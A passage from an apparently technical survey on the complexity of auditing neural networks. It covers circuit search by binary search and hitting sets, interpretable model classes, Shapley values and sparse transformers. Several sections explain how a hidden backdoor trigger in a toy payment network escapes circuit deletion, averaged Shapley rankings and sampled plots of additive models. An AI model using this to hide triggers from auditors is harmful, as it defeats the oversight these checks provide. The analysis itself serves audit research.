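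2. The method comes within any percentage of the smallest size that the analyst chooses, with more computing time for more precision. The proof uses a different graph problem that is known not to allow this.
3. The method is always fast and is wrong on only a small number of networks of each size.
4. The method is always fast and is right with high probability on every network.
5. The method is always right and is fast with high probability.

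Some of these results rule out less than the list suggests. The second does not rule out a method that always finds a sufficient circuit within a fixed factor of the smallest size, such as twice that size, though for necessary circuits the proofs exclude every constant factor. The third applies only to methods that fail on a small number of networks. It does not rule out a method that fails on a small fraction, such as one network in a thousand, because the number of failures would grow exponentially with network size.

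All five compromises also require the circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly. Practical tools usually allow the output to change a little. This is probably the compromise that matters most to practitioners, but Adolfi and colleagues leave it to future work.

### Finding a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search

A quasi-minimal circuit can be any size, as long as it is faithful and has one component that is known to break it when removed. There are still exponentially many candidates, but a simple search finds a quasi-minimal circuit quickly.

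An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how. Their toy network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and combines six components with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its arguments are 1:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The two copies of x1 cancel, and so do v4 and v5, so the network outputs x2. A circuit is a subset of the components, and here it counts as faithful only if it outputs x2 on all four inputs. Suppose an analyst removes the components in the order v6, v5, v4, v3, v2, v1:

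| Number removed | Components left | Output | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v1 to v6 | x2 | yes |
| 1 | v1 to v5 | x2 | yes |
| 2 | v1 to v4 | x1 | no |
| 3 | v1, v2, v3 | x2 | yes |
| 4 | v1, v2 | x1 XOR x2 | no |
| 5 | v1 | x2 | yes |
| 6 | none | 0 | no |

The search does not compute this whole table. It goes as follows:

1. Mark the full network "yes" and the empty circuit "no".
2. Test the circuit halfway between the two marks, with three components removed. It is faithful, so the "yes" mark moves there.
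3. Test a circuit halfway between three and six removals, say the one with four removed. It is unfaithful, so the "no" mark moves there.
4. The marks are now next to each other. Stop, and return the circuit at the "yes" mark (v1, v2 and v3) with the component that separates the marks (v3) as its breaking point.

Each test halves the distance between the marks, so a network with n components needs about log2 n tests, or about 20 for a million components. The search works even if the answers switch back and forth along the sequence, as they do in the table, because any sequence that starts with "yes" and ends with "no" must contain a "yes" directly followed by a "no".

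The analyst can remove components in any order, but starting with those that seem unimportant, for example because their gradients are small, tends to give smaller circuits. For a single input, each test takes only one run of a reduced network.

The search needs an end at which the behaviour is gone. Adolfi and colleagues get one by removing every neuron, including the output. Removing only hidden units fails for behaviours that the network shows by default. For example, the payment network refuses a payment when all its hidden units are zero, so a refusal has no breaking point among them.

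### Three other queries with fast algorithms

Quasi-minimal patching avoids the problem of default behaviour. The analyst chooses a source input with the desired output and copies the values of more and more units from that run into runs on other inputs. At least one of these runs gives a different output from the source when no units are copied, and all of them give the source's output when every unit is copied. The same binary search can therefore find a set of units that transfers the behaviour, and a unit in that set whose removal makes the transfer fail for at least one input. For example, an analyst can explain a refusal by copying values from the run on a refused payment into runs on approved ones.

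Finding neurons that respond to a concept is another fast query. The analyst supplies inputs that contain the concept, inputs that do not, a threshold and a minimum number of neurons. A neuron qualifies if its activation reaches the threshold on every input with the concept and stays below the threshold on every input without it. To answer the query, the analyst runs each input through the network once and checks each neuron's activation. In the payment network, only b qualifies when the concept is the phrase and the threshold is 1.

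A neuron can respond to a concept without influencing the output. Adolfi and colleagues note that the query stays tractable if it also requires that silencing the neuron has an effect. But an assessor needs examples of the concept before starting, and one who doesn't suspect the phrase will not supply them. If the network represents a concept jointly across many neurons, the query may find no single neuron that qualifies.

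Checking robustness is also manageable when there are few suspect units. But to guarantee robustness over every input, the known method tries every input and every subset of the suspects, so it also needs a small number of input units. This makes it suitable for a control system with a few switches but not for a language model. The method also gives no information about units outside the suspect set, so the assessor must already have a good idea of which units produce a behaviour.

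### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues use the XOR network to distinguish four meanings of "minimal". The network has only 64 subsets of components, so one can count how many satisfy each definition.

| Kind | A faithful circuit such that | Example | Subsets that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks it | all six components | 16 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | 8 |
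| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit is smaller | v1 | 1 |

In this network, all 16 faithful subsets are quasi-minimal, so quasi-minimality excludes none of them. Even the full network qualifies, because removing v1 breaks it, although v6 contributes nothing. Local minimality excludes v6 but allows pairs that cancel each other. In the circuit v1, v2, v3, removing v2 or v3 alone breaks the output, but removing both leaves it intact. Subset-minimality excludes such pairs but still allows the circuit v2, v4, which is twice as large as necessary.

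Local minimality also depends on how finely the analyst divides the network. The circuit containing v2 and v3 is locally minimal if they are separate components, but not if they form one block, because the analyst can then remove both at once. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, a post by Arcuschin and a co-author, describes a similar effect in a widely used set of tests for circuits. Its example circuits pass the tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality but contain smaller circuits that also pass. The examples are artificial, so they show that the tests can mislead but not how often this happens.

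Stronger guarantees require more tests. For a network with n components, binary search takes about log2 n tests and gives a quasi-minimal circuit. Going through the components once and removing each one the circuit doesn't need takes n tests. Repeating such passes until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit in at most about n²/2 tests. For 1,000 components, the three methods take about 10, 1,000 and up to 500,000 tests. The difference is manageable if each test is one run of the network, but not if each test calls a verifier.

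More tests do not always produce a smaller circuit. In the XOR network, removing components one at a time, in any order, leaves the five components v1 to v5, because removing any single component other than v6 changes the output. The binary search above found a three-component circuit with two tests.

### When greedy removal works

Greedy removal gets stuck here because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. The circuit containing only v1 is faithful, adding v2 makes it unfaithful, and then adding v3 makes it faithful again. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful.

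If the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that every subset of an unfaithful circuit is also unfaithful, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. The pass keeps a component i only if removing it would make the current circuit unfaithful. Later steps only remove components, so any subset of the final circuit that lacks i is also a subset of that unfaithful circuit, and is therefore unfaithful. This holds for every component the pass keeps, so removing any group of components from the final circuit would make it unfaithful.

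The payment network is monotonic because none of its hidden units counts against approval. Most networks have negative weights and are not monotonic when analysts set removed components to zero. Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity with a stricter test, in which the circuit must match the network within a tolerance for any values of the removed components that the network could produce on a chosen region of inputs. Adding a component to the circuit then only replaces a free value with one the test already allowed.

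The proof also requires the allowed values to combine freely, so that one component's value from one input can occur with another component's value from a different input. In real networks the values of different components often depend on each other, so this condition can fail. An analyst could allow all combinations anyway, but the circuit would then have to work in states that the network never reaches, so it would probably be larger.

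For finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size without monotonicity, even on a single input, Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity as open.

### Approaching the smallest circuit with hitting sets

Even under monotonicity, greedy removal can end with a circuit much larger than the smallest. Hadad and colleagues approach the smallest circuit indirectly, through blocking sets. A blocking set, or necessary circuit, is a group of components such that every faithful circuit includes at least one of them. If the test is monotonic, a single check can show that a group is a blocking set, because it is one exactly when the full network is no longer faithful without it.

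Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. Any circuit that does so is also faithful, because if it weren't, the components outside it would form a blocking set. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set of components that "hits" every blocking set.

The algorithm tests the removal of each component, then each pair, then each triple, and collects the blocking sets. After each round, a solver computes the smallest hitting set for the collection. This is another NP-complete problem, but solvers often handle it well. If the hitting set is faithful, it is a smallest possible circuit. If not, its size is still a lower bound, and the next round can raise that bound.

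In the payment network, tested over all eight inputs, removing a changes the decision on the plain payment, and removing b changes it on payments where only the phrase leads to approval. Removing c changes nothing. The blocking sets are therefore {a} and {b}, the smallest hitting set is {a, b}, and one more test confirms that this set is faithful. The XOR network shows why the method needs monotonicity. Removing any one of v1 to v5 leaves an unfaithful circuit, so the algorithm would return all five as the smallest circuit, although v1 alone is faithful.

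Redundancy makes the method require much more computation. For the payment with the phrase, no single unit or pair is a blocking set, so the search succeeds only when it reaches the triple. A network with 100 components has about 160,000 triples, and one with 10,000 has about 1.7 × 10^11.

In their experiments on small image networks, Hadad and colleagues stopped at triples of neurons or convolutional filters. They used a verifier for each test, so that a circuit's faithfulness held over a whole region of inputs. Binary search was fastest but found the largest circuits, greedy removal took longer and found smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was slowest. In some runs the greedy circuit was the same size as the hitting-set lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit existed. When the two sizes differ, the greedy circuit is larger than the smallest possible one by at most the difference.

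### How an unsafe network passes the easier checks

If a developer finds a circuit for a dangerous behaviour and deletes its breaking point, the behaviour may continue, because the deletion is guaranteed to break the circuit but not the whole network. For the payment with the phrase, binary search can return a circuit containing only component a, which is then the breaking point. Deleting a from the whole network leaves the approval in place, since b and c are each sufficient for it. Running the network once more with a deleted would show this for that payment, but would not detect a backup that becomes active only on other inputs.

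Superfluous components can also mislead an assessor. A quasi-minimal circuit of 1,000 neurons comes with evidence that one of them matters, but the other 999 may contribute nothing to the behaviour, and any meaning the assessor reads into them may be spurious. Even the breaking point may explain little. In the circuit v1, v2, v3, the search singled out v3, but v3 matters only because it cancels v2, while v1 carries x2 to the output. Quasi-minimality is therefore weak evidence about what causes a behaviour.

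The most serious gap is untested inputs, such as payments with the phrase. A better kind of minimality would, if anything, make this gap worse. If no input on the list contains the phrase, the smallest faithful circuit is a alone, so the search would remove b as superfluous even though b holds the backdoor.

An assessor could extend the binary search to every input without running more tests, but each test would become a "for all" question of the kind verifiers are used to check. This is feasible for a small network or a limited region of inputs. For a language model, a quasi-minimal circuit can suggest where to look and which interventions to try, but it cannot support a claim that the model has no other way of producing the behaviour.

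### Why circuit-finding tools disagree

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that circuit-finding tools disagree because fast tools solve an easier problem than the one their users have in mind. One well-known algorithm, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, removes each component in turn if doing so changes the behaviour little. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. That would explain the complaints that such tools find circuits that fail outside the tested inputs, contain components that do nothing, and change with the task and the settings.

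A simpler explanation also fits the complaints, namely that a network can have several correct circuits. The XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits, so two flawless tools could return {v2, v4} and {v3, v5}, which share no components. If this is the main cause of disagreement, faster computers and better algorithms would not remove it. Both explanations can be true, and the published conflicts do not show which matters more.

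Trained networks may also have structure that makes circuits easier to find than in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle and give redundancy as an example. If many circuits produce a behaviour, a heuristic search will find one more easily, but each circuit is a competing explanation of the behaviour. The greedy circuits that matched the hitting-set bound are some evidence of such structure, though only for small image networks.

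An earlier paper, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tests whether six published circuits preserve the behaviour, confine it to a small part of the model and contain nothing superfluous. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these standards, while those they had discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

More recent evidence concerns how analysts choose to report and compare circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They extracted circuits from an ordinary version and one with 75% of its weights held at zero, then compared each version's ten most important attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text).

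The apparent agreement between the two models came almost entirely from how the software broke ties, because many heads had equal scores. When it ordered tied heads by their position in a list, the overlap score (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists) was 0.67. That is about eight shared heads out of ten, which would suggest that the two models use much the same mechanism. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about half a shared head on average, even though the extracted circuits and their scores were the same.

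They also compared groups of connections between components. The overlap was 0.16, nearly the same as for a random baseline that took the scores into account. The groups came from two different models, which may really differ, so the low overlap does not show that the extraction was unreliable. Repeated extraction from a single model gave a much higher overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but this is not strong agreement, because random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

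Other findings were more stable. The ranking of three training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. They also removed from the sparse model the components that appeared in circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in circuits for the individual rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The removed components therefore mattered for combining rules, even if another method would have selected different ones.

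## Restricting the model to a class that is easy to question

Questions about ReLU networks are hard because these networks can compactly encode any logical formula. A developer could avoid the difficulty by choosing a type of model that can't do this, such as a decision tree or a linear model. People often call such models interpretable without saying which questions are easier to answer about them. Barceló and colleagues define interpretability relative to a given query. One class of models is more interpretable than another if the query falls in a lower complexity class for the first than for the second.

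### Three queries and three kinds of model

The comparison of the classes uses three main queries. The first is to find the smallest change to an input that flips the decision, and the second is to find the smallest sufficient reason for the decision. The third is to count, when only some features are fixed, the ways of filling in the rest that lead to approval.

A decision diagram tests one feature at a time, and each answer leads to another test or to a decision. Barceló and colleagues consider diagrams in which no path tests the same feature twice. A decision tree is a diagram whose paths never rejoin. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant and approves if the total is at least 0.

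| Query | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Sigma-2-P-complete |
| Counting approvals | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |

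Both simple classes beat multilayer networks on most queries, but neither is easy for all three main ones.

Decision trees show where the difference comes from. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so an analyst can count approvals by adding up the inputs that reach each approving leaf. The smallest change is also easy to find, because the analyst can count how many features on the path to each leaf with the opposite decision differ from the input, then take the lowest count. A sufficient reason has to rule out every leaf with the opposite decision, and several features may be able to rule out each one. Finding the smallest such set of features is a hitting-set problem like the one for circuits, and Barceló and colleagues prove it NP-complete even for a single tree.

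They also show that, if the weights have few digits and an unproved but plausible assumption holds, finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. This is of little practical use, because the query is already NP-hard for networks with only a few layers.

### A linear model worked through

Take a linear model with four yes/no features, weights 5, 3, −2 and 1, and a constant of −4. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1) the score is 5 + 3 + 0 + 1 − 4 = 5, so the model approves. The smallest sufficient reason takes three steps:

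1. For each feature, work out how far the score falls if the feature flips. The falls are 5, 3, 2 and 1. The third feature counts as 2 because changing it from 0 to 1 would bring in the weight of −2.
2. Sort the features by this number.
3. Fix features from the top of the list until the score stays at or above 0 even when all the others take their worst values. With only the first feature fixed, the score can drop to 5 − 2 − 4 = −1. With the first two fixed, it can't drop below 5 + 3 − 2 − 4 = 2.

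The first two features are therefore a sufficient reason. No single feature is enough, since even the most helpful one isn't. The answer is not unique, because the first feature paired with either the third or the fourth is also a sufficient reason.

Without sorting, the explanation ends up larger. Suppose an analyst goes through the features in their original order and drops each one that the explanation doesn't need. The analyst drops the first feature, because the other three alone guarantee a score of at least 0, and then can't drop any of those three.

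The same ranking gives the smallest change that turns the approval into a refusal. Flipping the first feature lowers the score to 0, which is still an approval, so a refusal takes two flips.

It is harder to count how many ways of filling in the remaining features lead to approval. With only the first feature fixed, the model approves seven of the eight. For large models, this amounts to counting the combinations of weights that stay within a limit, a version of the knapsack problem. If the weights are small whole numbers, an analyst can take the features one at a time and keep a tally of how many combinations give each total. Barceló and colleagues also show that the count can be approximated quickly and accurately for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks.

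Looking for a trigger is Sigma-2-P-complete for ReLU networks but simple here. The auditor sets every feature the attacker controls to its most favourable value and every other feature to its least favourable, then checks whether the model approves. In this example, an attacker who controls the first two features can force approval, but one who controls only the first cannot. The payment network's decisions also happen to fit a linear model, which approves when v + s + 2p − 2 is at least 0. Anyone can see from the weights that the phrase is enough by itself.

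### Queries that are hard even on decision trees

An auditor will usually have more than three questions. In *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) propose a logical language for writing new questions. Its variables stand for inputs, which may have blank features. It has two basic statements, "the model approves x" and "y agrees with x wherever x is filled in". Users combine these with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all". A bank could use the language to ask whether its model would ever lend to a married applicant without children.

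Some short queries in this language are NP-hard even on decision trees. One is whether a partly completed application can be completed so that it is both approved and stable, meaning that changing any single feature would leave the decision the same. An auditor might well want to know this, since it separates secure approvals from those that depend on one answer.

Limiting the queries is one way to restore efficiency. Queries that use only "there is", or only "for all", take polynomial time on decision trees and on ordered diagrams, which test features in a fixed order. But queries that use only "there is" can't express that an input has no blanks. Arenas and colleagues therefore add three ready-made statements, for example that the model classifies an input as positive however its blanks are filled in. The larger language can express minimal sufficient reasons. Answering its queries is still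 tractable on linear models but NP-hard on trees and ordered diagrams.

The other way is to limit the model further. If an ordered diagram tests every feature on every path and has at most a fixed number of nodes per feature, any fixed query in the full language takes polynomial time to answer.

Their prototype ran 60 random queries from the tractable part of the language on 24 trees with up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves. The slowest query took 2.5 seconds on a low-powered computer. So an auditor who asks only tractable queries about a single tree of ordinary size can get exact answers within seconds.

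### Combining easy models

Developers often combine trees or linear models into an ensemble that decides by vote, because this tends to improve accuracy. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that both types of ensemble lose the advantage over neural networks, because all four queries in the table above are as hard for them as for a multilayer network.

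Some questions are hard to answer even for a combination of just two linear models. Suppose three features have weights 3, 5 and 6. One model approves a payment if the weights of the features present add up to at least 11, the other approves if they add up to at most 11, and the payment needs both votes. The pair then approves only when the total is exactly 11, which happens for 5 and 6. Deciding whether such a pair ever approves anything is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use this problem to show that checking a sufficient reason and finding the smallest change are both hard for two linear models. For finding the smallest sufficient reason, their proof of Sigma-2-P-hardness uses five linear models. The subset-sum argument needs large weights, since the tallying method also works for two models with small whole-number weights.

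An ensemble of decision trees is easier to question, as long as it has few trees. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so k trees with m leaves each give at most m^k combinations of leaves, which an analyst can check one by one. Three trees with 100 leaves each have up to a million combinations, but 100 such trees have up to 10^200. With a fixed number of trees, all the queries except the smallest sufficient reason take polynomial time. With many trees, the queries stay hard even if every tree has constant size. A developer who wants exact answers should therefore prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones, but popular tree ensembles often use hundreds of small trees.

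### Additive models

An additive model computes a score β₀ + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₙ(xₙ), in which each component depends on a single feature. It is more flexible than a linear model because each component can be any curve, including one computed by a small neural network, but the effect of one feature on the score never depends on the value of another.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the sorting method still works if the analyst can find the highest and lowest value of each component. This is easy when each feature takes one of a few listed values, because the analyst can try them all. It is also easy for splines, which are curves made of simple polynomial pieces. It is hard for neural components with continuous inputs, even though each has only one input, and checking a sufficient reason is then coNP-complete again. Additivity still helps in that case,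 because finding the smallest sufficient reason takes only polynomially many calls to an NP solver, whereas the same problem is Sigma-2-P-complete for ordinary networks.

Checking that a feature never affects the decision is a global query that stays hard even in the simplest setting. Bassan and colleagues prove it coNP-complete for additive models with discrete inputs. A zero weight would confirm that the feature has no effect, but some features with non-zero weights also never affect the decision. If the score is 4a + 4b + c − 4 and all features are 0 or 1, c changes the score but never the decision. To rule out an effect, an auditor must show that the other features can't bring the score close enough to the threshold for c to change the decision, which is subset-sum again. In practice an auditor could require the feature's component to be constant, and accept that some harmless models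 will fail.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns the sorting method into a practical algorithm for neural components. The algorithm explains a single decision and lets the features outside the explanation vary only within a small distance of their actual values.

1. A verifier puts bounds on how far each component could lower the score. The algorithm tightens these bounds until it can rank the features.
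2. A binary search over the ranking finds how many of the top features have to stay fixed, with a verifier checking the whole model at each step.

For n features, the second stage needs about log₂ n checks of the whole model, whereas a greedy search needs n and can return larger explanations. The table gives average explanation size and computing time.

| Dataset | New algorithm | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
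|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans (FICO HELOC) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new algorithm was slower than both greedy versions on the home-equity data, where ranking the features probably took most of the time. It still depends on a verifier, and it works because most of the verifier's computation is on very small networks.

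Users normally read an additive model by plotting each component at sampled points. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the method took 5 to 7 seconds, but a verifier could confirm only 31% of the explanations on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data, because the samples had missed peaks or dips in the curves. A developer could hide a trigger in such a peak, for example by making the model approve any loan for one exact amount. A verifier that bounds the component over the whole range would find it. An additive score can't contain a trigger that relies on an interaction, where each value is harmless unless the others are present.

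### Shapley values and rare triggers

Many explanation tools give each feature a number for its contribution to an output. The most common choice is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Let E(S) be the average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the others vary at random. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [E(S ∪ {i}) − E(S)],

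where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. In other words, the analyst fixes the features one at a time, notes how much fixing i changes the average output, and averages this over all possible orders.

If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the payment network approves 5/8 of payments. For the unverified payment v = 0, s = 0, p = 1, fixing p first raises the approval rate by 3/8, to 1. If v or s is fixed first, the rate falls to 1/2, and fixing p later raises it by 1/2. Since p comes first in a third of the orders, its Shapley value is 1/3 × 3/8 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 11/24. The other two features get −1/24 each. The three values add up to 3/8, the difference between this payment's output and the average.

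The formula has exponentially many terms, so exact values require some structure in the model. The results below assume that the features are independent.

For the score of an additive model, the Shapley value of a feature is its component minus the component's average. In the four-feature example, with each feature equally likely to be 0 or 1, the values are 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Bassan and colleagues show that computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score is #P-complete, even though the only added step is applying a threshold to the score.

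Decision trees allow exact values for the decision itself, and Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and Monet proved in 2021 that a larger class, deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits, does too. In a decomposable circuit, the parts joined by "and" share no features, so their probabilities multiply. In a deterministic circuit, the parts joined by "or" are never true together, so their probabilities add. A single pass through the circuit therefore gives E(S).

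Some tensor networks, which compute an output by multiplying arrays of numbers, are also tractable. In a chain-shaped network, each feature's value selects a small matrix, and the output comes from the product of these matrices. An analyst can average over a feature by replacing its matrix Mᵢ with the average matrix Aᵢ. Multiplying the matrices Aᵢ + zMᵢ gives a polynomial in z, and the coefficient of z^k is the sum of E(S) over all sets S of k features, so this sum over exponentially many sets can be computed in polynomial time. Tensor networks with many cross-links lack this advantage, because even evaluating them exactly is #P-hard in general.

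Auditors can miss a backdoor even with exact Shapley values, because these values are averages. Suppose the phrase appears in one payment in a million. For an ordinary approved payment without it, the Shapley value of p is about −0.0000004. For the unverified payment that contains it, the value is about 0.92, so an auditor who explains that payment will see the problem immediately. But auditors often rank features by the average size of their Shapley values over a sample of typical inputs. Over the whole distribution, this average is 0.25 for v and about 0.0000015 for p, so p, the trigger, ranks last.

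The auditor could make the phrase more common in the reference data, but would have to suspect it first. Treating all values as equally likely exposes a trigger that consists of one feature, but not a 40-bit trigger, because random inputs almost never contain it. The auditor needs to find the largest effect a feature can have on any input, which is again a "there is" question.

### Whether a capable model can belong to an easy class

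If a class of models makes it easy to find unsafe inputs, some ReLU networks have no compact equivalent in that class, or none that anyone can find efficiently. Otherwise, a program could quickly convert any ReLU network into an equivalent model in the class and find the unsafe inputs there, which would contradict the hardness results.

How much a restriction limits the model depends on the class and on the function to be computed. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of features are 1, is an example. A linear model can't compute it for two or more features. A decision tree needs 2^n leaves for n features, or about a million for 20, but an ordered decision diagram needs at most two nodes per feature. Some other functions require impractically large ordered diagrams.

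A capable model may still belong to an easy class, since useful behaviour may not require the networks that are hard to translate. For tables of data, the loss of accuracy can be small. Bassan and colleagues note that neural additive models were competitive on such tasks. The restriction looks much less promising for language, because the effect of a word depends heavily on the words around it. In an additive model, "not" can't reverse the meaning of whatever follows. No competitive language model belongs to any of the classes above.

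Researchers who want readable language models have therefore tried designs that seem easier to understand, without any proof that questions about them are tractable.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known attempt in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

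They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that performed each task well, holding units outside the circuit at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. The circuit for closing nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model misjudge the depth. They confirmed this on the full model, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.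 Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence that a circuit is right than good performance on the task used to find it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient. For a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still lists this limit as unresolved.

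Sparsity also gives no guarantee that queries become tractable, because verification is hard even for the very sparse networks in Soltanalian's proof.

A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits in most comparisons, but it questioned whether they reflect what the model does. The author invented a meaningless task in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit for this task, with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The circuit for choosing the right pronoun had about 10 nodes.

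In another test, the full model usually chose the right pronoun whether or not the two people in a sentence had the same gender. The author ran 100 circuit searches using only sentences with different genders, and many of the resulting circuits relied on a shortcut that failed completely when the genders matched. The author blames the search method, not sparse training, and concedes that setting removed units to zero, rather than to their averages as Gao and colleagues did, may have made the problem worse. This test is more worrying for a safety assessor than the first because the circuits were small and readable but wrong about inputs outside the sample.

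Both studies began with a known task, but with a hidden behaviour the task isn't known in advance. Reading the connections directly, without choosing a task first, would be more useful. Gao and colleagues think this may be possible for the string circuit, which uses 9 of its main components' 41 connections. They are less hopeful about the nesting circuit, where six channels alone have 283 connections.

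In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights without first choosing a task. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and checking whether this undid most of the damage. By their strictest standard, they explained 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

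Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights still have no reliable explanation. A weight that matters only when a rare trigger is present would have almost no measurable effect on ordinary text, so the method would probably leave it unexplained too.

An alternative is to limit how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 could be active at each position in the text. They gave a language model a description of a neuron and asked it to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model of equal ability and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce a prediction, and the median was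 12. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide, but it is unclear whether this would hold for a model trained on more varied text.

Dense models may also be easier to interpret than people assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a language model with no special training made verbs agree with their subjects. If this holds for more complex behaviour, there is less reason to use 100 times as much compute for a sparse model.

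### Attention design and concentrated circuits

Grouped-query attention, a common design that developers adopted to save memory, may also make some models easier to study. In standard attention, each head has its own queries and keys, which determine the tokens it attends to, and its own values, which determine what it copies. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values.

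In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The models ranged from 160 million to about 7 billion parameters. For each task, Venkatesh removed the most important attention heads one by one until performance fell by 80%.

| Task | Heads removed, standard attention | Heads removed, grouped-query attention |
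|---|---|---|
| Working out which person receives something | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 to 28 (smallest model fails the task) | 2 to 6 |
| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 50 to 135 | 1 |

Model size made much less difference within each family than the choice of family did. But the two families also differ in training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention. Part of the gap may come from what counts as one removal, since six or seven query heads share each set of values in these Qwen2.5 models.

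For the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for recalling facts is in the first layer. Much of the later computation may depend on that layer, so removing a head there could destroy a behaviour that other parts of the model carry out. In that case, identifying the head would not explain how the model produces the behaviour. Venkatesh proposes training matched models with and without grouped-query attention to show how much of the difference is due to that design.

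## Reading a simplified stand-in for the model

A developer can also keep the original network, however dense, and train a simpler model to imitate it. Analysts then study the simpler model to answer their questions. It could be a decision tree or a compiled program, but most work on language models uses sparse replacement networks, which imitate one layer at a time. Their findings apply to the original only to the extent that the simpler model imitates it faithfully.

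### How a sparse copy works

A transformer carries a list of numbers for each token, 768 of them in the small language model GPT-2. Each layer updates this list twice, first through its attention heads and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feedforward network like those in the hardness proofs. Individual MLP neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so their activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the list in more readable units called features. Building one takes five steps:

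1. Run the model on a large body of text and record the list h at one layer for every token.
2. Multiply h by a matrix, add constants and apply ReLU. This gives a much longer list z of feature activations (24,576 in one autoencoder for GPT-2), most of which should be 0.
3. Give each feature a direction, which is itself a list of 768 numbers. Multiply each direction by its feature's activation and add the results to get a reconstruction ĥ.
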